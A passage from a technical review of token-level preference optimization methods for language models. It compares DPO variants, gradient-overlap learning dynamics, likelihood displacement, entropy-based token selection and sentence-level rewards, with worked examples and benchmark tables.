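Each probability is conditional on the preceding text, and setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary DPO. *TIS-DPO* (2024) takes the weights from two extra models, π⁺, which favours high-reward tokens, and π⁻, which favours low-reward ones:

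$$\rho_t = \log \pi^+(y_t) - \log \pi^-(y_t), \qquad w_t = k\, e^{\mu \min(U,\, \max(L,\, \rho_t))}$$

The limits *L* and *U* bound the log-ratio $\rho_t$ so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate. If π⁺ gives "argon" a probability of 80% and π⁻ gives it 20%, then with *k* and μ set to 1 and no limits, its weight is 4. A negative μ gives more weight to tokens that π⁻ favours. Developers can obtain the two models by giving one model opposite prompts, by training separate models on chosen and rejected responses, or by running DPO once normally and once with the labels swapped.

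*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores each token using a DPO model trained beforehand. The score $\hat r_t$ is computed from that model's log-ratios, using the identity described earlier. Each token's weight is $1 + \alpha \hat r_t$ in the chosen response and $1 - \alpha \hat r_t$ in the rejected one.

In the earlier example, "argon" scored 0.58, "carbon dioxide" scored −0.42 and the first three sentences scored zero. With α at 0.5, "argon" in the winning answer gets a weight of 1.29, "carbon dioxide" in the losing answer gets 1.21, and "Nitrogen" in the losing answer still gets 1. Training therefore pushes down the true sentence about nitrogen almost as hard as the false one about carbon dioxide. Zhu and colleagues write that training would gradually raise the probability of a good token in a rejected response, but their derivation requires positive weights, so training still directly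 pushes such a token down, only less strongly.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TGDPO won 43.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 34.3% on Arena-Hard, while DPO won 41.7% and 30.4%. The difference was larger when Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss stopped falling. DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score dropped to 30.7%, about the same as before training, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%.

It is less clear that TGDPO gained by picking the right tokens. TGDPO still won 42.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when its token scores came from a much weaker DPO model, which won only 34.8%. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but we'd expect the same result if the exact scores hardly mattered. The published formula multiplies each log-ratio by a β of 0.01 and an α of 0.5, so a token that the DPO model made ten times as likely would get a weight of about 1.01. Unless the code scales the scores differently, those weights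 are almost the same as ordinary DPO's.

### Training only selected tokens

Other methods give most tokens a weight of zero. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, introduced SePO, which first trains a small "oracle" model with DPO. The log-ratio between the oracle and its own starting model gives each token a score. SePO keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in the chosen response and the 30% with the lowest scores in the rejected one:

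$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{n_w}\sum_{t \in S_w} \log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \frac{\gamma}{n_l}\sum_{t \in S_l} \log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\right)$$

Here $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sets of selected tokens, $n_w$ and $n_l$ are their sizes, and γ is a scaling factor. The loss no longer directly changes the probability of "nitrogen" in the losing answer, provided the oracle ranks it outside the bottom 30%. But because the 30% quota is fixed, the loss still pushes down the probability of 15 tokens in a 50-token answer with one wrong word.

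SePO, using an oracle with 1.1 billion parameters, raised LLaMA2-Chat-13B's win rate on Arena-Hard from 12.0% to 15.5%, while DPO raised it to 13.5%. Part of SePO's advantage probably comes from changes other than token selection, since it also averages log-probabilities and drops the reference model. SimPO, which does both but trains on every token, reached 14.7%.

Unlike TGDPO, SePO was sensitive to the quality of its scores. When the oracle was trained on less than 70% of the preference data, the 13-billion-parameter policy ended up worse than before training. SePO was also less reliable in maths and coding, where it beat the other methods in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that skipping tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning the policy should learn.

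Selecting tokens seems more useful when the training responses are poor. On an older dialogue dataset with lower-quality responses, DPO reduced the same 13-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score from 12.0% to 10.6%, while SePO raised it to 13.6%. Leaving out most of the tokens may have kept the model from learning the flaws in those responses.

*ConfPO* (2025) needs no oracle. It selects the tokens whose probability under the policy is below the average for the response:

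$$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) < \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})$$

This rule takes little compute, but it assumes that the words the policy was unsure of are the words that caused the preference. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on sycophantic responses, which tell people what they want to hear, and corrected versions of them. The overlap between the words ConfPO selected and the words that differed between the two versions scored 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. A random selection of the same size scored 0.59. The policy was very confident about some of the sycophantic words.

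ConfPO also did worse than DPO at reducing sycophancy. After ConfPO training, 70.3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses were free of sycophancy, compared with 86.8% after DPO. Lai and colleagues used the same training settings for every method, so tuning each one separately might narrow the gap.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes Pivotal Token Search, a way to find decisive tokens that takes more compute. Like VinePPO, it samples continuations to estimate the chance of success from different points in a solution. A token is pivotal if writing it sharply changes that chance. In the report's example, GPT-4o started a maths problem with a 31% chance of success. The estimate after each token used 529 continuations, which keeps the standard error to about two percentage points. The example also distinguishes pivotal tokens from merely improbable ones, in line with Lai and colleagues'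 doubts about ConfPO.

Phi-4's developers used the search to make pairs for the first of two rounds of DPO. In the atmosphere example, such a pair would set "argon" against "carbon dioxide" after the same three sentences. The shared text cancels out, so training acts directly on the decisive choice. The second round used about 850,000 pairs of whole outputs, judged by GPT-4o. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* credits DPO with gains in maths, coding, reasoning, robustness and safety, but this claim covers both rounds and doesn't isolate the effect of pivotal tokens.

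### Are these methods really token-level?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object in *TokenRatio* that TDPO and TIS-DPO still fit a preference between whole responses. This describes the mathematics correctly, because both methods add up their token terms inside a single σ, so one outer weight still covers the whole pair. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) likewise places both methods within one general preference objective.

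Nguyen and colleagues' alternative, TBPO, assumes a separate preference at each position:

$$P(y_{w,t} \succ y_{l,t}) = \sigma\!\left(S(s_{w,t}, y_{w,t}) - S(s_{l,t}, y_{l,t})\right)$$

The score *S* is either the expected reward after choosing the token or its advantage, and *s* is the prompt plus the text so far. In its logistic form, the resulting loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,[d_t(y_w) - d_t(y_l) - \log w_t]\right)$$

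where $d_t$ is the log-ratio for token *t* and *T* is the length of the shorter response. The factor $w_t$ corrects for one response already being ahead of the other before token *t*. The experiments used a related loss from the same family. Each position now has its own outer weight, so training pushes less where the policy already favours the winning response's token.

TBPO adds no information about which tokens were good, though, because every comparison takes its winner from the label on the whole response. Nguyen and colleagues answer that the method compares growing pieces of text rather than judging isolated tokens. But it still matches tokens by position. If the winning answer opens with "Dry air is mostly nitrogen" and the losing one with "Gravity", TBPO compares "Dry" with "Gravity", which gives the policy no useful signal about either word. The comparison isolates the choice of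 token only where two responses first differ after identical text.

The derivation also treats the probability that a whole response wins as the product of its token-level win probabilities. If two responses of two tokens each are equally good, this gives each a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of winning. Those chances add up to 0.5, but they should add up to 1 because one response has to win. TBPO is better understood as an approximation that may work well in practice, and Nguyen and colleagues call it a "surrogate".

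They trained two models on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of chat preferences, and averaged the scores on six tests of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness and maths:

| Training method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating chosen responses | 55.6 | 63.8 | not given |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 | 1 h 52 min |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 | 2 h 29 min |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 | 5 h 40 min |
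| TBPO, advantage version | 60.7 | 70.5 | 2 h 38 min |

TBPO did best with both models. Removing the correction $w_t$ lowered its score with Llama to 68.4 and halved its lead over DPO. The older methods' advantages were small or inconsistent. TDPO scored higher than DPO with one model and lower with the other, while TIS-DPO gained about half a point over DPO but took three times as long.

### What a higher win rate leaves open

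Most of this evidence comes from broad chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. A win rate measures how often the judging model preferred the trained policy's answers, but not why. A policy that learned to check its facts could have the same win rate as one that learned to answer in the first sentence and then stop. A few stock phrases that the judging model favors could also raise the win rate. The requests are new, which rules out simple memorization of the training answers, but stock phrases can work on new requests too.

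Some of the differences are also small in absolute terms. TGDPO's 4.4-point lead over DPO in one MT-Bench comparison amounts to three or four of the benchmark's 80 questions.

Nguyen and colleagues' test on a new task is more informative. They had models trained on UltraFeedback summarize 200 Reddit posts, without training them on any summaries. TBPO had the highest length-adjusted win rate and the shortest summaries. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such a result is hard to attribute to stylistic overfitting. But TBPO's responses were also shorter in ordinary dialogue, and brevity helps in summarization, so a general habit of being brief could explain much of the gain. That habit would be a stylistic disposition, since it carried over to a new task.

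Tests of a specific trait are easier to interpret. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, the advantage version of TBPO scored 53.3 with Llama and DPO scored 48.5, each with a standard error of about 1.5. Stock phrases can't directly raise a multiple-choice score, so this is moderate evidence of a change beyond wording. With Mistral, the gap was only 2.1 points, and TIS-DPO scored higher than both.

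### Using token weights to reduce sycophancy

Lai and colleagues trained models to play a therapist in Chinese-language dialogues with autistic children, and targeted a single trait, sycophancy. Here, a sycophantic therapist agrees with a child's wrong answer or abandons the exercise when the child changes the subject.

For the training pairs, a language model wrote wrong or evasive replies for the child, and a therapist model responded. GPT-4.1 then made the smallest edit that would turn a sycophantic response into a proper one, or the reverse. An expert removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing. The responses were so short that, even with small edits, the two in a training pair were only 37% similar on average.

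TD-DPO finds the text that the chosen and rejected responses share. In the rejected response, it gives shared tokens a weight of 0.5 and all other tokens a weight of 2. Every token in the chosen response keeps a weight of 1. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 168 of the 182 test responses were free of sycophancy after TD-DPO, compared with 158 after DPO. A human expert's ratings showed a similar gap, and the gaps were about twice as large with two other models.

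DPO also made the therapist repeat itself. Lai and colleagues attribute TD-DPO's better behaviour to smaller changes in the shared words. However, when two responses open with the same words, ordinary DPO already cancels the pushes on that opening. TD-DPO pushes it up with a weight of 1 and down with 0.5, so training makes the shared opening more likely. The method therefore includes some plain imitation of good text. Their comparison of different weightings is consistent with imitation helping:

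| Weighting | Net push on a shared opening | Free of sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response only | −0.5 | 80.8% | 17.2 | 5.28% |
| None (ordinary DPO) | 0 | 86.8% | 17.8 | 4.13% |
| Both responses | 0 | 90.1% | 11.0 | 1.41% |
| Both, with shared tokens at zero | 0 | 87.9% | 9.3 | 0.45% |
| Rejected response only (TD-DPO) | +0.5 | 92.3% | 7.8 | 0.33% |

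The push on the opening can't fully explain the differences, because the three versions with a net push of zero also differ from each other. Shared words after an edit follow different text in the two responses, so the pushes on them don't cancel exactly. Reducing the weight of these words from 1 to 0.5 to 0 made the responses shorter and less repetitive. But removing them, a form of masking that Mask-DPO applies using factuality labels, left more sycophancy than TD-DPO did.

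These results show that the trained behaviour extended to new dialogues of the same kind, but not that the model had become less sycophantic in general. Every test dialogue contained a wrong or evasive reply from the child, so a therapist that never agreed would have scored 100%. Clinicians' ratings of 50 simulated conversations provide a partial check, because good practice in this therapy includes praising correct answers. TD-DPO scored 3.27 out of 4 for following the therapy's principles, the highest of the models tested.

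Lai and colleagues also report a test of "transferability" on SAA, a set of multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests an answer that may be right or wrong. For this test, they trained the original Qwen model on nine-tenths of SAA's data instead of using the model they had trained on therapy dialogues. TD-DPO reached 73.5% accuracy and DPO reached 70.8%, a difference of about seven questions. The result shows that the method can work on a second dataset. Testing the therapy-trained model on SAA without further training would have shown whether it had learned to resist wrong suggestions outside therapy, and whether it could still accept correct ones.

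## How training on one passage changes behaviour elsewhere

Token weights and masks determine which tokens contribute to the loss, but training on those tokens can change predictions elsewhere, because a model uses the same parameters at every position of every text. If a mark on "Carbon dioxide comes third" changes a parameter, the model also uses the changed parameter when it answers questions about rivers, Mars and tax law. For an update to change one span alone, its effects would have to cancel out in every other context, and nothing in an ordinary loss favours such an update.

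### The gradient-overlap rule

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a first-order rule for how much one training step changes predictions elsewhere. Let *u* be a trained token together with the text before it, and let *o* be any other token in any other context. A policy-gradient step moves the weights by $\eta A_u \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u)$, where η is the learning rate and $A_u$ is the advantage. For a small step, the effect at *o* is the dot product of that movement with the gradient at *o*:

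$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(o) \approx \eta\, A_u\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u)$$

The dot product of the two gradients is positive if the weight changes that make *u* more likely also make *o* more likely, near zero if they barely affect *o*, and negative if they make *o* less likely. For a marked span, the right-hand side becomes a sum over the marked tokens. Masking a token removes its term from the sum, but training on the remaining tokens can still change the masked token's probability.

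Ren and Sutherland derive the rule for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and Ren (2025) extends it to GRPO in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. To test the rule, Ren and Sutherland trained small models on 5,000 chat examples and tracked the probability of responses that never appeared in training. During supervised fine-tuning, paraphrases of the trained answers became more likely at first, then less likely as the pull from the trained answers weakened and those answers took up more of the total probability. Random orderings of the trained answers' words became less likely from the start. During DPO, paraphrases of rejected responses lost probability faster than paraphrases of chosen ones.

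Some of the spread was unwanted. Training on the answer to one question also made that answer more likely as a reply to a different question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why fine-tuned models sometimes use facts or phrases from unrelated answers.

Passages can also overlap without being similar in meaning. Responses written by ChatGPT strongly influenced one another in training, however different their content. Marking a false claim to teach accuracy could therefore affect text in the same style more than it affects other false claims.

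The rule covers one small training step, and adding up thousands of steps requires the overlaps to stay fairly stable. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the overlaps change during language-model fine-tuning but their directional structure stays stable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a linear approximation doesn't automatically remain accurate during fine-tuning, though penalizing distance from the pretrained model can keep it accurate.

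### A worked example with a shared weight

Suppose a model's tendency to assert a doubtful fact is the sum of a shared weight *s* and a topic weight *t*, with a separate *t* for each topic. All the weights start at zero, and training must lower the tendency by 2 on every trained topic. With one trained topic, any pair with *s* + *t* = −2 meets this requirement. A pure local fix would be *s* = 0 and *t* = −2, and a fully general disposition would be *s* = −2 and *t* = 0.

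Gradient descent ends up halfway between them. The tendency depends equally on both weights, so every step changes both by the same amount, and training stops at *s* = *t* = −1. An unseen topic has its own topic weight, which training does not change, so its tendency falls by 1 because of the change in *s*.

With four topics, the shared weight *s* changes on every step, but each topic weight *t* changes only on its own topic's steps, so *s* moves four times as far as each *t*. Solving *s* + *s*/4 = −2 gives *s* = −1.6 and *t* = −0.4, so an unseen topic falls by 1.6. In both cases, this is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

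More examples of the same topic wouldn't change the result, but more topics would, which fits Mask-DPO's finding that adding topics helps more than adding questions. The result also depends on how strongly the shared weight affects the tendency. If moving *s* by 1 changes the tendency by *a*, then after training on *n* topics, an unseen topic falls by

$$\frac{2na^2}{1 + na^2}$$

| Trained topics | Fall on an unseen topic, *a* = 1 | Fall on an unseen topic, *a* = 0.5 |
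|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The same token-level feedback could teach one model mostly a local fix and another mostly a general disposition, depending on what each had learned before.

The example leaves out a lot, including what *s* represents. If *s* is a readiness to assert anything at all, training also makes the model vaguer about nitrogen, unless other training examples reward well-supported statements. In real models, topics overlap to different degrees and weights combine nonlinearly. Common optimizers rescale each weight's step, so they may not find the smallest-weight solution. Developers also stop training early or penalize drift. The example treats the tendency as a single number, whereas a model writes a sequence of tokens that each depend on the ones before.

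### Shared internal features

A change can spread in three ways. It can affect other contexts that share the same internal features, as in the example. It can alter a token early in a response, which can lead to different text later. And in reinforcement learning, the changed policy generates different samples, which later rounds train on.

A feature is a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, that corresponds to some property of the text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning on a narrow domain creates strong biases in activations, which simple tools can use to identify the domain. This makes shared features a plausible cause of the broad misbehaviour that sometimes follows narrow fine-tuning, but finding such a bias doesn't by itself show that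 behaviour has changed.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made small changes, mostly in late-layer features related to formatting. Adjusting those features directly recovered about 80% of the gain from training. A few features can therefore account for most of an improvement across many prompts, although the change that spread from prompt to prompt was largely in how the model presented its answers.

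To detect a changed feature, researchers have to compare the model before and after training on the same text, because a model that writes different text will also have different activations. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model on maths problems, changing only the layers after layer 12, and measured features at layer 12. The features still shifted, and those that initially accompanied correct answers generally became more active. Layer 12 responded to any given text exactly as before, so the whole shift came from changes in what the model wrote.

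### Early tokens that redirect the rest of a response

Suppose training makes a model begin its answer about the atmosphere with "By volume, the percentages are". The rest of the answer may improve even if training hasn't changed how the model would continue any given opening, because the model is now continuing a better one. In that case, the new weights change the opening, and in-context carry-over improves the rest of the answer.

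In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team measured how much a few tokens matter. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained on maths using two reinforcement-learning recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. On the trained models' own answers, the base and trained models made almost the same predictions at more than 98% of token positions with SimpleRL and more than 83% with DAPO.

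The team then mixed the models while they wrote. One model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a threshold, the other model supplied the next token. These were the results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| Tokens replaced | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL's tokens in the base model's answers | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
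| Base tokens in SimpleRL's answers | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO's tokens in the base model's answers | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base tokens in DAPO's answers | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing only the first few tokens where the models differed had a measurable effect, even though the base model generated everything after them. Many of the replacements looked interchangeable with the original tokens to a human. Where the models differed most, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL.

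The replacements took place during generation, not training, and the trained model had to read the whole answer to supply the right token when it was needed. The experiment therefore shows that a few token choices account for the improvement, but it does not show that training on those tokens alone would reproduce it. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) ran a similar replacement experiment and attributes the sparse changes to policy-gradient updates concentrating on low-probability tokens.

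Developers can check for this kind of spread by having the model continue the same response opening before and after training. If the two versions then behave alike, training mainly changed how responses begin. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the gradient-overlap rule to models that refuse harmless requests, and it tracks only the first token of each response. This simplifies the calculation but would miss any change that appears only later in the response.

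### Samples that later rounds train on

DPO on a fixed set of pairs trains on the same text throughout, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy writes new responses each round. A small change in one round therefore alters the training data for the next. Traits that nobody rewarded can grow this way if they tend to accompany rewarded ones.

Soubki and colleagues describe the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let *s* now be the amount of some trait in a response, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If each response keeps the same trait score, the average level of the trait changes by

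$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones contain a caveat. Caveats then appear in 60% of answers. If an update based on a reward that doesn't depend on caveats raises the share of correct answers to 60%, without changing how often each kind has a caveat, caveats will appear in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64% of answers.

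In one experiment, researchers trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers then gave the model 512 questions with wrong suggestions and measured how often changing the suggestion changed the answer. When suggestions had been right 75% or 90% of the time in training, two of the three runs in each condition followed almost every wrong suggestion. At 50%, one of three did. At 10% and 25%, and in runs trained without suggestions, the suggestions had almost no effect on the model's answers.

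The Price equation matched the measured changes to within 0.016, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the equation is an identity that holds whatever causes the probabilities to change. Soubki and colleagues describe it as accounting rather than forecasting. Following suggestions was also a way to earn reward. Their example question has four options, so a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, but following one that is right 90% of the time usually gives the correct answer. The model learned this strategy in training and kept using it when the suggestions were wrong.

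Runs with equally accurate suggestions ended at opposite extremes, as we'd expect if small early differences reinforced themselves through later samples. A single training run therefore can't reliably show whether a local reward will produce a general habit.

### Training on a fifth of the tokens

If updates spread through shared weights, training on a few tokens should be able to improve whole responses. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, tested this in maths training. They selected tokens by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

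$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Entropy is close to zero when one token is almost certain. It is at least 0.90 at the start of sentence 4, where the reference model gave carbon dioxide 60%, argon 30% and everything else 10%. In the reasoning that Wang and colleagues analysed, over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy included "however", "suppose" and "since", and Wang and colleagues describe such tokens as forks in the reasoning.

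They trained three base models with DAPO, which rewarded correct final answers, and masked all but the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Average accuracy over six maths benchmarks was:

| Model size | All tokens trained | Top 20% by entropy | Average length, all tokens | Average length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| 14 billion | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
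| 32 billion | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. After maths training, the 32-billion-parameter model also did better on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, if it had trained on only the top 10% or 20% of tokens. So the improvement from masked training wasn't limited to maths. But the models also wrote longer answers after masked training, so some of the gain may come from a general habit of reasoning for longer.

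The natural control is a random selection of tokens. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a random 20% and reached 42.6% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for all tokens. They also compared several selections in a second set-up, with a different dataset and number of training steps:

| Tokens trained | Average over four maths tests | AIME only |
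|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4% | 5.8% |
| Random 20% | 33.7% | 8.1% |
| Highest entropy | 34.4% | 1.8% |
| 20% with the most widely spread attention | 22.1% | 4.6% |

On average, training on high-entropy tokens was hardly better than training on random ones, and on AIME it was worse. Random selection works because every token in a response has the same advantage and its gradient updates the same weights, so a random fifth of the tokens gives a noisy estimate of the full update. This comparison used the model size at which Wang and colleagues had also found almost no benefit, so it doesn't explain their larger gains with larger models.

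The last row shows that training on badly chosen tokens can damage a model's output beyond those tokens. Li and colleagues chose tokens whose attention was spread over many earlier positions, which is a different property from uncertainty about the next token. Five of the eight runs collapsed into very short answers, unstable lengths or degenerate reasoning, although training had acted directly on only a fifth of the tokens.

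Other comparisons favour choosing tokens by entropy in some settings. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026), which ran each comparison three times, found that in text-only reasoning, training on high-entropy tokens consistently beat training on random ones, especially when the selection was small. In models that also process images, the two worked about equally well. *TIP* (2026) studied distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's predictions. Training on half the tokens, chosen by the student's entropy, matched or beat training on all of them on most benchmarks, but smaller selections often did worse.

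It is also unclear whether high-entropy tokens are forks. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the top 1% of tokens by entropy were mostly ones like "sqrt", "times" and line breaks, while words such as "Wait" and "Perhaps" were common among the least probable tokens. Wang and colleagues ranked frequent words by average entropy, which may explain part of the disagreement.

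All of these maths experiments trained the model on only a small part of each response, but the reward was still based on the final answer. They show that training on a small part can be enough to teach a skill that improves the whole response, but not that judging only that part would teach the same skill.

### When the update lowers the probability of good text

Overlap can also make feedback counterproductive. For example, DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and show that the lost probability can shift to text with the opposite meaning.

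They trained models on a single prompt with one-word responses. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much likelier. To choose a word, a model compares its internal state with a vector $W_z$ for each word *z*. Training on the pair changes the log-probability of any third word by an amount proportional to

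$$W_z \cdot (W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}})$$

plus a term that is the same for all such words. "No" and "Never" both express denial, so the subtraction removes most of that component. What remains is whatever makes "No" different from "Never", such as being less emphatic, and "Yes" may match that difference well. The feedback meant "deny it plainly", but most of the denial cancelled out of the update.

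For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score they call CHES:

$$H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. They trained models on groups of 512 chat pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen responses lost, and with low scores they gained. The number of edits separating the two responses didn't predict the loss. This is mildly reassuring for methods that rewrite one marked span, although ordinary chat pairs rarely differ by a single phrase, so the test says little about such extreme cases.

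Training a model to prefer refusals can make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had models write two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests, then trained them with DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. Training cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding ordinary imitation of the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

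Ren and Sutherland identify another cause, which they call the squeezing effect. Pushing down an unlikely token moves most of its probability to whichever token was already the most likely. Suppose a rejected answer names neon as the third gas, and neon accounts for all of the remaining 10% in the atmosphere example. A negative update lowers neon's raw score by 1 minus its probability and raises every other gas's score by that gas's own probability, all multiplied by the step size. With a step size of 1, the result is:

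| Gas | Before | After pushing down neon | After pushing down carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 60% | 71% | 44% |
| Argon | 30% | 26% | 44% |
| Neon | 10% | 3% | 12% |

Correctly penalising the wrong answer "neon" has made the right answer less likely and the policy's most likely mistake even more likely. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments, the log-probability of the text formed from the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63, while almost every other response they tracked became less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* also attributes this effect to negative updates, whose errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply.

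Squeezing is worst when the rejected response is already unlikely. The models that lost refusals had written both responses themselves, so squeezing probably isn't the main cause there. It matters more when the rejected text comes from people or from another model. Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. After four passes through the DPO data, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained the ordinary way 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. For GRPO, Ren uses the overlap between tokens to find the parts of wrong answers that training should not penalize, which improved average maths scores across several models.

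The table's last column suggests that negative marks are safer on mistakes the policy makes often than on mistakes it would rarely make. Lowering the probability of carbon dioxide, the policy's most common mistake, raises the probability of argon from 30% to 44%.

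## What happens outside the marked passages: experiments with span labels

Experiments with labelled sentences and phrases show how much a label changes the text around it and the text a model writes later. Most of these experiments try to reduce false statements. Their results are harder to interpret because a model can make fewer false statements by getting better at telling what is true, by saying less, or by reacting to corrections already in its context.

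### A reward after every sentence

Wu and colleagues introduced Fine-Grained RLHF in 2023 and tested it on models that are tiny by today's standards. The method gives separate rewards to separate parts of a response. The simpler of their two experiments trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language. After each sentence, a tool called Perspective scored the toxicity of the text so far from 0 to 1, and the sentence's reward was the amount by which it lowered the score. These rewards add up to the usual whole-response reward plus a constant, so training with sentence rewards differed from training with a whole-response reward only in where the reward arrived.

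On new prompts from the same collection, GPT-2's most toxic of four samples had an average toxicity score of 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per response, and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also harmed fluency less. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another model, rose from 9.58 to 9.77 with sentence rewards and to 11.75 with whole-response rewards.

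Localizing the reward clearly helped, including on new prompts. But the responses were at most 48 tokens long, and Perspective supplied both the rewards and the final scores. A policy that had only learned to avoid words Perspective rates as toxic would have done just as well.

The second experiment used human marks. Annotators read answers that a small model had written from reference passages. They marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, marked false or unverifiable statements, and noted missing information. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each kind of error, scoring clauses, sentences and whole answers respectively. The reward for token *t* was

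$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} w_k\, R_k(x,y,j)\,[t = T_{k,j}] \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $R_k(x,y,j)$ is reward model *k*'s score for segment *j*, $w_k$ is that model's weight, and $T_{k,j}$ is the position of the segment's last token. With the weights in the main experiment, the end of sentence 4 in the atmosphere answer would earn −0.5 for being false and +0.3 for being relevant. The algorithm was PPO, which also credits tokens with later rewards. Words in sentence 3 could therefore share the blame if they made a false sentence 4 more likely.

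Annotators found fewer factual errors in the new policy's answers than in those of a policy trained on ordinary preferences. They preferred the new policy's answers for overall quality in 30.5% of comparisons and the other policy's in 24.5%, and judged the rest to be ties.

Wu and colleagues then removed one reward model at a time. The reward models' own scores on held-out questions were:

| Rewards used in training | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
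|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

When a policy was trained without the factuality reward, its factuality fell below its starting level. It should have held steady if marks on irrelevant phrases and missing information had taught a general habit of careful answering. Wu and colleagues found that this policy tended to answer directly without drawing on the passages, and invented facts as a result. A policy trained without the relevance reward copied long stretches of the passages.

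Both changes extended well beyond the marked phrases. They affected how the policy answered, such as how much it copied, but did not make it more careful in general.

### Masking the sentences with the wrong label

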